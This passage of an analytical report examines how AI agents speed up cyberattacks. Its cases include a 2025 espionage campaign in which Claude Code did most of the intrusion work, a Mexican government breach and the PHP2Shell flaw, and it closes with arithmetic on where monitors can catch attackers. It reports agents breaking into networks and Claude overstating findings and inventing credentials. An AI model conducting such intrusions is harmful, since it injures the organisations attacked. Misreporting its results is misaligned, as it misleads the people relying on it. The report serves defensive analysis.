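| AI does the work at each stage four times as fast | 85 | 57% |
| An agent works at the old speed but without waiting | 20 | 18% |
| Both | 5 | 5% |

Making every stage of the attack four times as fast saves only 15 hours, because most of the time was spent waiting. An agent that works no faster than a person at any stage saves 80 hours by not waiting between stages.

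The example assumes that an idle intruder is as easy to notice as a busy one. If only activity sets off alarms, removing the waits wouldn't make the intruder harder to notice, but it would still leave less time to respond. An alarm at the end of the first stage would give defenders 96 hours in the original case, 16 with the agent that doesn't wait, and four if the agent also works faster. A security team that checks its alarms once a day would be sure to see this one in time only in the original case.

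An agent may also be easier to detect than a person, because it can try many things in an hour and each attempt might trigger an alarm. Neither Anthropic's mapping nor AISI's tests on undefended systems measure how often agents trigger alarms.

### Familiar attacks, done faster

Reports from defenders suggest that most attackers are still using AI to do what they did before. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the agency, none of the weaknesses involved was new and attackers could already get everything the tools gave them. It said AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper, more numerous and more persistent.

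The NCSC had already predicted, in a forecast for the period to 2027, that AI would improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of attack (described in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, likewise said in early November that the danger arises "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

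This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, in which AISI says the models devised new techniques. But AISI tested two of the strongest models with their safeguards off, while many of the attackers the NCSC describes use cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access. Attackers also have little reason to invent new techniques while they can still exploit old weaknesses. And the NCSC can count only discovered attacks, so it may miss the most original ones.

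An attack that uses only familiar techniques may still have linked stages. The NCSC's warning concerned software, originally made for authorised security testing, that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Such an attack could move at a new pace even if MITRE's catalogue already lists every technique it uses.

Lower costs also let attackers try more often, which helps them even when defences stop most attempts. But an intruder who reuses known techniques is easier to recognise, as Lockheed Martin's defenders found in 2009. The NCSC says AI has not made established security practices obsolete, though organisations that neglect them have less margin for error.

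## The 2025 espionage campaign run mostly by an AI agent

The most detailed public example of an agent linking the stages of real intrusions comes from the espionage group with the maximum risk score in Anthropic's data. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write programs and run commands, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, so the attackers probably failed against most of their targets.

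Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but did not publish its evidence. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### What the agent did and what people did

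Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, the hands-on steps of the intrusions, and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It inferred this from the number, speed and pattern of the requests it received. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign.

These percentages measure the amount of activity, not its importance. Choosing a target might take five minutes, but the agent couldn't attack anything until somebody had chosen one. People also built the software that connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools and tracked each intrusion, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its estimate includes that work.

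| Phase | What Claude did | What people did | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets and starting the campaign | Very little | Chose the targets and set the campaign up | Still depended on people |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction | Faster, with hardly any human work |
| Finding and testing weaknesses | Found a way in and prepared the break-in | Approved the break-in | Did the work, but needed approval |
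| Stealing credentials and moving through the network | Tested stolen logins and worked out where they led | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to sensitive systems | Replaced people in routine steps, but needed approval |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the results by value | Approved what to take | Replaced people until the final approval |
| Documentation and handoff | Kept full records of the attack | Nothing reported | Replaced people |

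Anthropic gives times for two examples. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, breaking in and looking around inside, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours stealing data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on the task. People therefore contributed roughly 1% to 14% of the total working time.

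Nobody timed a human team against the same targets, so these figures don't show how much faster the agent was. An expert might also do some of these tasks in a few hours. Claude's clearer advantage was its ability to work on several targets at once. If an intrusion takes the agent four hours and an operator ten minutes to approve, one operator could, in principle, run 24 at a time.

Needing fewer people helps some attackers more than others. AI probably saved this state espionage group labour without making a leak much less likely, because its staff were never likely to warn its victims. Terrorists, however, often give themselves away by looking for help. A criminal who would otherwise have had to recruit skilled strangers could use AI both to save labour and to reduce the risk of a leak.

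The approvals could also slow an attack, because an agent may have to wait all night for permission. Anthropic reported how long people took to review Claude's findings but not how long Claude waited for approval. In the earlier invented example of a network intrusion, defenders had an 18% chance of noticing an agent that never paused. Their chance would rise only to 19% if the agent had to wait ten minutes for approval between stages, but to 45% if it had to wait ten hours each time.

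Some of the real campaigns lasted much longer than the hours in Anthropic's examples, since Claude kept track of its work over several days. Anthropic did not publish any victim's dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside a network before being discovered. It found signs that the group passed its access to other teams once it had the information it wanted, so intruders may have stayed in some networks after Claude's part was over.

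### Mistakes that slowed the attackers

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. Its reports included login details that didn't work and public information presented as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which used up some of the time it had saved them, though Anthropic doesn't estimate how much.

These mistakes may have given defenders an extra chance to notice the attack, because a failed login usually leaves a record on the victim's system. Anthropic doesn't report that any victim noticed a failed login. It considered the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which suggests that the campaign's human operators were there partly to catch them.

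### How the campaign came to light

Anthropic's detection systems picked up suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Anthropic hasn't said when the campaign began, so we don't know how long it had been running by then. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November, about two months after detecting it.

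The investigation took ten days, which is quick for one that covered about 30 organisations in several countries but slow compared with the attack. In Anthropic's example, Claude took at most six hours to steal data from a database. An organisation warned on the tenth day could have lost its data on the first. Anthropic reduced this risk by banning accounts during the investigation.

The victims could also have noticed the attack. Anthropic doesn't describe what they saw, but the attack's phases indicate what they could have seen. They couldn't see the choice of targets or the record keeping, which took place on the attackers' side. Reconnaissance touches the target's systems, but strangers scan internet-connected systems so often that one more scan is weak evidence of an attack. The break-in, the use of stolen logins and the removal of data all left evidence on the victims' networks. Using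 an agent didn't remove these steps, but it may have shortened the time the victims had to find the evidence.

### One provider and thirty targets

A victim's security team could have removed the intruder from its own network without learning that about 29 other organisations were also targets. Anthropic could see the group working on all the targets because Claude's part of every intrusion passed through Anthropic's systems.

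Suppose an observer has an independent 10% chance of recognising each attempted intrusion. A victim sees only one attempt, while a provider that sees all 30 has a 96% chance of recognising at least one, and can then search the same accounts for the others. The provider might still recognise the campaign only after several intrusions have succeeded.

Anthropic could also warn organisations that had not noticed the attack. This decision was easier than the one about whether to refer Jesse Van Rootselaar to the police, because Anthropic had records of an attack in progress and knew the targets.

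But Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, not what it did by hand or with other companies' models. It also couldn't remove intruders from a victim's network, so any access the group had already gained or passed on to other teams could have kept working after the bans until the victim closed it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Many security specialists objected that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check or use its findings. The report contained no indicators of compromise, which are digital traces (such as network addresses) that other organisations can look for in their own records. The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt." The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes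 a consultant's verdict of "90% Flex 10% Value."

Anthropic could notify only the victims it knew of. Publishing indicators might have helped others find and stop intrusions by the same group that did not involve Claude.

Outsiders also couldn't check the estimate of 80 to 90%, because Anthropic had the records. Anthropic's summary first put Claude's peak activity at thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

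Reports of AI-assisted attacks often rely on a single source. By mid-November 2026, the public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 attacks in which attackers had used or probably used AI. Only 57 had been reported by two or more independent publishers.

Other critics doubted that the campaign was new. Beaumont wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here", and DeepLearning.AI's article summarises similar doubts from other researchers, who had found that agents could not yet carry out tasks with many steps without human input and were not much more effective than decades-old hacking tools. Defenders also already knew how to deal with the common tools the group used.

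Anthropic largely agrees about the techniques. It wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and built its own software mostly to connect them. But it considers it new for an agent to do most of the work in real intrusions on this scale. In an operation Anthropic described earlier in 2025, people directed the AI throughout.

Critics had reasonable doubts about the AI's autonomy at the time. Even Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, got only halfway through AISI's simulated attack on average, which is consistent with a campaign in which people approved the main steps and most attempts failed. But the critics' argument no longer applies to the best models, which can now finish AISI's hardest test without human help.

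Some of the argument was about motives. When a US senator was alarmed by the campaign, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reports. Regulatory capture here means using regulation to hold back competitors. Anthropic has an interest in a report that presents its model as powerful and recommends AI for defence, and LeCun worked for a rival.

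Anthropic's later publications answer part of the criticism, but they don't let outsiders recalculate the 80 to 90% figure. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues described the group's tools and its movements inside victims' networks in more detail. They also wrote that a person directed the final transfer of data to the attackers' machine. The November report had listed downloading among Claude's autonomous actions, so people seem to have kept tighter control of the theft than that report implied. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators of compromise for several other campaigns.

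### A Mexican case with outside evidence

Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials from a campaign against Mexican public bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. This gave people outside the AI companies evidence they could examine. The breached organisations included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state governments, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit has not linked the attack to a known group and doesn't believe a foreign government was behind it.

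Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, analysed more than 350 files from the intrusion into a water utility in Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* supports much of what Anthropic had reported about the 2025 campaign. In the Monterrey intrusion, Claude again did most of the technical work using well-known techniques. Dragos judged that AI had cut the time to build tools from days or weeks to hours.

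Within hours of gaining access to the utility's office systems, Claude identified a server connected to the equipment that runs the water and drainage system. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. Dragos says that defenders therefore have less time between a break-in to office computers and an attempt on industrial ones. In this case the attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

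People seem to have been more closely involved in this attack than in the 2025 campaign. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican*, Gambit counted 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. This is an average of 32 prompts per session and about five commands per prompt. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands. A prompt may be only a small correction, so we can't compare these figures directly with Anthropic's four to six decision points per campaign. Still, they suggest a person working alongside an AI more than one occasionally approving its work.

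The case also shows that a provider may see only part of an attack. The attacker used Claude to carry out the intrusions and OpenAI's models to analyse the stolen data, so neither company could see all the work. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and* reports that the campaign lasted two and a half months. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and then banned the accounts, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Gambit, an outside company, therefore seems to have uncovered the campaign before Anthropic stopped it.

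### From approval to full autonomy

By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers of every kind it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, working in the way it had described in 2025. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results. One criminal group used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic also found that greater autonomy didn't always mean greater harm, since a person had directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

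Two months later, Google reported a campaign against French websites in which its analysts believe AI ran the whole intrusion, with no person involved at any stage, even to give approvals (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). In September, Google had not yet seen such an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

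The Russian-speaking hackers' tools were fast but left noticeable traces that victims could detect if they were watching closely enough. An AI company would have seen less of the activity, because the hackers ran some of the models on their own machines.

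## How quickly software flaws are exploited after disclosure

Intruders often get in through a flaw that the software's maker has already announced, so many intrusions are preventable. Defenders have two limited periods in which to stop an attack. The first runs from the disclosure of a flaw to its first use in an attack. The second runs from an intruder's entry into a network until somebody discovers the intrusion or the intruder does the damage.

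An organisation that patches a flaw before attackers exploit it stops everyone who relies on that flaw, without having to detect them. Once an attacker has broken in, defenders have to find the intruder early enough to respond.

### Where the clocks start and stop

Published figures for the time to exploitation measure different intervals. Some start on the day the software's maker announces the flaw and others on the day it releases a fix. The end point can be the first observed attempt or the first confirmed break-in.

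The time from disclosure to first exploitation is negative if attackers use a flaw before it is disclosed, and the average depends heavily on whether such cases are counted. For example, if attackers first use one flaw 10 days after disclosure, another 5 days after, and a third 12 days before, the average is 1 day with the third flaw and 7.5 days without it.

These averages also leave out the large majority of flaws, which attackers never use, so an average of three days doesn't mean a newly announced flaw will probably be attacked within a week. Recent averages can also be too short, because a report published that autumn can't include a flaw disclosed in September but first exploited the following March.

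Dwell time, the usual measure of the second interval, ends when the intrusion is discovered. The intruder may already have stolen everything of value by then, or may keep access for weeks afterwards.

### Exploitation was speeding up before capable AI

The security company Rapid7 found that in the third quarter of 2026, attackers were exploiting high-severity flaws in an average of three days. The same research found that 29% of exploitation began more than a week after disclosure, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). An organisation that needs a week to install a fix will therefore often, but not always, be too late.

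Most of the fall to this level happened by 2023, when AI models were still poor at exploiting flaws. Mandiant, an incident-response company that Google owns, measures the average time from the release of a fix to exploitation. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Even the Gemini model that Google's researchers tested in 2025 succeeded at only 6% of challenges that involved exploiting flaws. Rapid7's figure of three days may not be comparable with Mandiant's figures, because the two companies see different attacks and may count differently.

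In its forecast to 2027, Britain's NCSC said system owners were already racing to deal with disclosed flaws. It expected AI tools to increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

Some evidence suggests that AI has since sped up exploitation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. But the overall pace can rise without shortening the time from disclosure to exploitation for each flaw. If researchers find twice as many flaws, attackers can exploit twice as many without exploiting any of them sooner.

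*High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 found AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked and that people still drove most attacks. This suggests that AI isn't the main reason for the three-day average. But the average measures the time until the first attacker uses a flaw, so a small minority of attackers with AI could determine that time for many flaws. Investigators may also miss an attacker's use of AI.

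The effect of a further reduction in the time between disclosure and exploitation would depend on how quickly an organisation installs fixes. This table shows how many days an organisation would be exposed to attack under invented timings.

| Organisation installs the fix after | Attacks begin on day 30 | Attacks begin on day 3 | Attacks begin on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 days | 0 | 7 | 9 |
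| 30 days | 0 | 27 | 29 |

For the slowest organisation, nearly all the harm comes from the fall in the time to exploitation from 30 days to three, which left it exposed for 27 days. If AI now cuts three days to one, that adds only two more days. The quickest organisation was safe at three days but isn't at one, so faster exploitation now takes away an advantage that only careful defenders had.

Many organisations are closer to the bottom row. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports figures from the telecoms company Verizon on flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack. Organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of those detected on their systems, and they were taking longer to do it.

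### What a short dwell time means

Dwell times, which measure how long intruders are in a network before they are detected, have also fallen, again mostly before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In the cases Mandiant investigated, the median was 416 days in 2011, 24 in 2020 and 16 in 2022. It fell to 10 days in 2023 and rose to 11 in 2024.

Zhang reports that about 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, so the median must be over a week.

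A short dwell time can mean that defenders are finding intruders sooner or that attackers are finishing sooner, so it isn't always good news. A gang that locks a company's files and demands a ransom reveals its own presence, which ends the dwell time even if defenders hadn't detected the intrusion.

A hypothetical example distinguishes the two explanations. Suppose defenders discover an intruder at a constant rate, the intruder finishes the attack at another constant rate, and defenders learn of the intrusion once the attack is finished.

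| | Discovery rate per day | Completion rate per day | Average dwell time | Discovered before the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 days | 50% |
| Defenders three times as fast | 0.15 | 0.05 | 5 days | 75% |
| Attackers three times as fast | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5 days | 25% |

Average dwell time halves in each of the last two rows, but defenders stop three-quarters of the attacks in one and a quarter in the other.

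Dwell time is how long intruders are present before the victim knows. In Mandiant's figures for 2024, the median was ten days when victims discovered the intrusion themselves and 26 when an outsider, such as the police, told them. It was only five days when the attackers told them, typically with a ransom demand, so the shortest median came from cases in which the victims had failed to stop the attack in time.

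Spies have no reason to reveal themselves, so they can steal data within hours of breaking in and then go undetected for months. If AI speeds up the theft, the published dwell time, which runs from break-in to discovery, may not change. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) reports that hackers can now get in and out of company networks faster than ever. To show whether defenders are keeping up, incident responders would need to publish both dwell time and how often victims discovered an intruder before any serious damage.

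### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, which could let a stranger run code on a server. The case involved AI-assisted discovery, a leak and AI-assisted attacks, and its dates are unusually well documented.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024, before the AI audits, while fixing a problem from an earlier audit. Nobody knew then how an attacker could use it. Each possible fix risked breaking other software or causing new problems, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural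 failure".

The security company Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026, as part of an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a way to exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported another method of attack on 24 August.

Three teams found the same flaw within two weeks, so an attacker with similar tools might find it too. The teams were not a random sample, since there was a concerted effort to examine PHP at the time. Still, measuring the time from disclosure to exploitation assumes that attackers start when a flaw becomes public, and that assumption gets weaker as AI makes it easier to find flaws independently.

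The fixes came 71 days after Calif's report, even though the work was now the foundation's top priority. AI had helped turn an old suspicion into a demonstrated attack in under two weeks. The developers still had to repair parts of PHP that handle nearly every request to a PHP site, without breaking those sites.

They planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but details leaked two days earlier. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, which kept circulating after Calif deleted it. The foundation also accuses Chainguard of distributing the fix to its own users early, letting attackers study it before everyone else had it. Chainguard did not respond to requests for comment. The foundation brought the release forward by a day.

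Attackers may have started even before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. The time to exploitation for these flaws therefore depends on which events one measures between.

| Start | Stop | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Calif's private report, 11 August | First attempts, 17 October | 67 |
| Release of the fixes, 21 October | First attempts, 17 October | −4 |
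| Release of the fixes, 21 October | Most of the known firewall break-ins, 23 to 24 October | 2 to 3 |

Many organisations took precautions before they knew whether they could install the fixes in time. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Japanese banks went offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. These precautions caused predictable disruption but gave organisations time to install the fixes, which made sense when nobody knew how soon a reliable attack would appear.

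A day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. The BSI is Germany's cyber security agency.

Attackers soon broke into decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract and record intruders. One researcher recorded 35 break-ins on decoys deliberately set up to favour the attacker. These break-ins proved that real attackers could exploit the flaws, but not that the attacks would work on ordinary servers. As of 26 October there were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation and no mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company Palo Alto Networks had just withdrawn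 its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

But attackers had already used the flaws successfully. On 29 October, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company Dream had found 24 compromised firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out of a network, and that most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October. Another company had seen at least six successful uses of the flaws. Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on a small number of its customers' firewalls, and *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) puts the number of compromised systems at 25.

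Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese group, partly because the attackers used Chinese tools and AI models. It also found that the group had installed Claude Code. The attackers started from about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them to 240 targets and broke into 24. On 22 of those, they only left a way to get back in. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

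Dream found the campaign within about a week, a short dwell time by historical standards, but too late to prevent the theft. It thought the attackers probably still had access to that organisation's internal network, along with passwords and a full list of its users.

By early December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was asking whether the episode was a real emergency or an overreaction to flaws found by AI. The numbers can make it look like an overreaction. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the flaws potentially affected 22.6 million systems on the internet, so the firewalls that Dream found were about one in a million of those. No site running WordPress, the popular publishing software, was known to have been compromised by 30 October.

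The number of known victims may be small because the fixes and shutdowns protected many sites, or because the flaws were hard to use. There is good support for the second explanation. German officials gave it at the time, and dozens of experts expected that most attackers would have to tailor an attack to each target, as the group behind the firewall campaign had done.

The case also suggests that AI cannot immediately turn every published fix into a mass attack. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said that the whole industry had spent nearly a week using extensive AI resources to try to exploit the flaws, without producing attacks that worked reliably and indiscriminately. However, the security company Trail of Bits said it had privately built an attack that worked against standard configurations. A less scrupulous group could have done the same and kept it secret.

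Many systems may also stay open to attack indefinitely. The October fixes cover only versions of PHP that its developers still support, and the networking company Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a fix.

### Faster, cheaper and more persistent

On 24 November, the NCSC said that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Martin reports that the AI agents described in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* search more exhaustively than people working without such tools and learn from their failures immediately.

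In an example from the NCSC, a forgotten key (a digital credential left where others can find it) might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can now find it in minutes. Figures for time to exploitation don't include this change, because they count from the date a flaw is disclosed and nobody discloses a forgotten key. AI may therefore be shortening attackers' searches by more than the published averages suggest.

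The agents are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person but is ten times as likely to set off an alarm in any hour, the chance of an alarm during the attack is the same for both, but defenders have a tenth of the time to respond to the agent.

Familiar tools can still do harm. One of these was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, though the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. A week later, the agency argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the leading models changes the risks for all organisations.

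### Defenders with AI

AI also helps defenders, so far most clearly by finding flaws before attackers do. In early November, the NCSC's Richard Horne said that AI was letting people find and fix flaws "faster than ever", as Martin reports. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

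Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both findings could be true, because attackers can also use AI against forgotten keys and other weaknesses unrelated to newly found flaws, and victims may report attacks weeks after they happen.

A fix protects only those who install it, and publishing one also helps attackers find the flaw. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an AI agent, which Google and Mandiant found attacking without human input, used flaws for which fixes already existed. Installing those fixes would have protected an organisation from those attacks, however fast the agent worked.

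More flaws also mean more work for the people who check and repair them. Between 1 July and 21 October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. If AI produces plausible reports faster than people can check them, a serious flaw may wait longer.

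Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that problems of offence are technical while problems of defence are political (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server loses one target, but a defender whose agent crashes one causes the kind of outage they are meant to prevent. The PHP developers' long argument over which fix would do the least damage illustrates Flake's saying.

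AI can also speed up the investigation of an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Siddik (2026) notes in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that investigators reportedly used AI to reconstruct thousands of the agents' actions in hours. However, the safety filters on commercial models couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so they blocked the investigators from analysing real attack commands.

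Reconstructing an attack quickly helps the victim close the intruder's remaining ways in and warn others. But reconstruction begins only after somebody has noticed the attack, so the time it takes can't be compared directly with the time an agent needs to break in. Siddik warns that existing measures of AI's hacking abilities also lack a common scale, because they count different tasks under different conditions.

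No common measure yet compares the speed of attackers and defenders. To build one, researchers would have to time both sides on the same flaws and intrusions. For each flaw, they would record when a working attack first existed and when half of the vulnerable systems had the fix. For each intrusion, they would record when the intruder got in, when the first serious damage occurred, when the first alarm went off and when the victim shut the intruder out.

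## Where monitors can still catch an attack

AI has changed some steps of an attack much more than others, and the evidence for these changes is uneven.

| Step | Case | Effect of AI | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and planning | Las Vegas, where a soldier asked ChatGPT about explosives | Probably faster, and newly visible to OpenAI | Weak on speed, since nobody knows how long he would have taken without it |
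| Voicing violent thoughts | Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI banned the attacker's account eight months earlier | Newly visible | Strong, since OpenAI confirms the ban |
| Finding a helper | Palm Springs, where the bomber allegedly had an accomplice as well as a chatbot | Not removed | Weak, since it rests on untested allegations |
| Laboratory work | The Active Site trial of novices with and without AI | Little changed | Moderate, from a randomised trial of 2025 models |
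| Buying synthetic DNA | No known plot | Unchanged | Weak, since it rests on reasoning and not on cases |
| Preparing an intrusion | The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned | Probably faster, and newly visible to Anthropic | Moderate, from one company's records |
| Working inside a network | The 2025 espionage campaign run mostly by Claude | Most human work removed | Moderate, with outside evidence from a similar Mexican case |
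| Exploiting a software flaw | PHP2Shell, where AI helped turn an old suspicion into an attack | Discovery faster, mass attacks still hard | Strong on the dates, weaker on AI's share of the work |
| Reaching the target | The school stabbing in Pirkkala | Unchanged | Weak, since it rests on a few cases |

No known physical plot shows AI removing a step. Computer networks are the only place where AI has clearly taken over work that people used to do. This fits an earlier OpenAI statement, reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, that most bad actors were adding AI to old methods to move faster, without gaining new offensive abilities.

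Most attackers therefore still pass through points where someone could notice them, and commercial AI has added another. Some of these points are much better for monitoring than others.

### What makes a good monitoring point

A monitor stops an attack only if the attacker passes the point it watches, the monitor recognises the attacker, the warning comes early enough, and somebody acts on it. If each step has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the monitor stops about 66% of attacks. If people act on only one in five of those warnings, it stops about 15%. Even if the monitor recognised every attacker that passed it, that figure would rise only to about 16%.

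Monitors should watch steps that attackers cannot easily skip. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, suggests that companies identify the steps that hold attackers back most and concentrate safeguards there. An attacker who badly needs AI help with a step is less likely to attempt it without that help.

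Harmless people should also rarely look like attackers at that point. Otherwise the monitor either raises more false alarms than anyone can check, or ignores weak signals and misses real attackers.

A warning has to come early enough to leave time for a response. The time needed might be weeks for a police investigation or minutes for a computer that can block a login by itself.

Finally, a particular person or organisation should be responsible for acting. Japanese police had evidence against Aum Shinrikyo months before the subway attack, but no single force had a clear duty to use it.

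More false alarms are tolerable when mistakes are easy to reverse, such as a wrongly blocked login that a company can restore in minutes, than when they can't be undone, such as a visit from armed police to an innocent person.

### AI providers

Attackers can avoid chatbot monitoring by planning without a chatbot, but the attackers in Las Vegas, Pirkkala and Tumbler Ridge all used ChatGPT. OpenAI had only days to act on the warnings in Las Vegas, but it had eight months after it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

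It is much harder to tell attackers from other users. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. An automated monitor flags 90% of them and one in 100,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then read the flagged chats and keep 80% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

| | Planning violence | Everyone else | Share who are planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
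| All users | 1,000 | About a billion | One in a million |
| Users the monitor flags | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Users the reviewers keep | 720 | 200 | 78% |

The monitor is very accurate by most standards, yet 92% of the people it flags are harmless, because harmless users outnumber planners by a million to one. The reviewers make the flags useful, since 78% of the people they keep are planning violence. But the company still misses 280 planners, because the monitor never flags 100 of them and the reviewers dismiss the other 180. If Jesse Van Rootselaar was already planning the attack, her case most resembles those 180.

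If each review takes 20 minutes, all the reviews together take about 3,600 hours, or a year of full-time work for two people. A large company can easily afford that. But if the monitor flagged one harmless user in 1,000, the company would need about 185 reviewers, and fewer than 4% of the users still flagged after review would be planning violence.

The results also depend on how many users are planning violence, which nobody knows. If only 100 of the billion users were, the same monitor and reviewers would refer 72 of them and 200 harmless people, so only 26% of the referrals would be right. A company can learn this share only by following up its referrals.

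OpenAI recently made more than 200 referrals in a quarter. That rate is close to the invented total of 920 if the example covers a year, but it doesn't show how accurate the referrals are. The company used to refer 15 to 30 cases a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. If the two figures count the same thing, referrals have risen at least 25-fold. Violence among users can hardly have grown that much, so most of the increase probably comes from changes in OpenAI's policies and detection.

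### The poison and bioweapon queries

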